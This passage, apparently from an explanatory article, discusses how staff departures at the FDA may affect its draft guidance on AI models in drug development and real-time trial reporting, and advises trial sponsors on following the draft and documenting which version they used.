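These departures probably threaten the real-time trials more than they threaten the draft. Makary and Walsh were the most visible supporters of real-time reporting, and in June Schell wrote that nobody had yet replaced them in that role. The draft has support within the agency that doesn't depend on one commissioner. It came out before Makary became commissioner, staff in the drug centre wrote it with several other parts of the agency, and the centre has had a council to coordinate its AI policy since 2024.

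Turnover at the FDA can still delay the final guidance, which needs approval from people with the authority to commit the agency. An acting commissioner may have more urgent business. The FDA has also lost some expertise. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as the drug centre's contact for questions, has left the agency. Fakhouri told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads and governs the FDA's agency-wide work on AI.

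The FDA said in its April request for information that it would apply the draft guidance's considerations in the early-phase pilot, even though every page of the draft is marked "Not for Implementation". Sponsors would therefore be unwise to wait for the final version before testing a high-risk model. They should follow the draft where it fits, explain any departures and ask the review team to confirm important points in writing. They should also state in the credibility assessment plan which version of the guidance they followed, because a final version could appear while the trial is enrolling.
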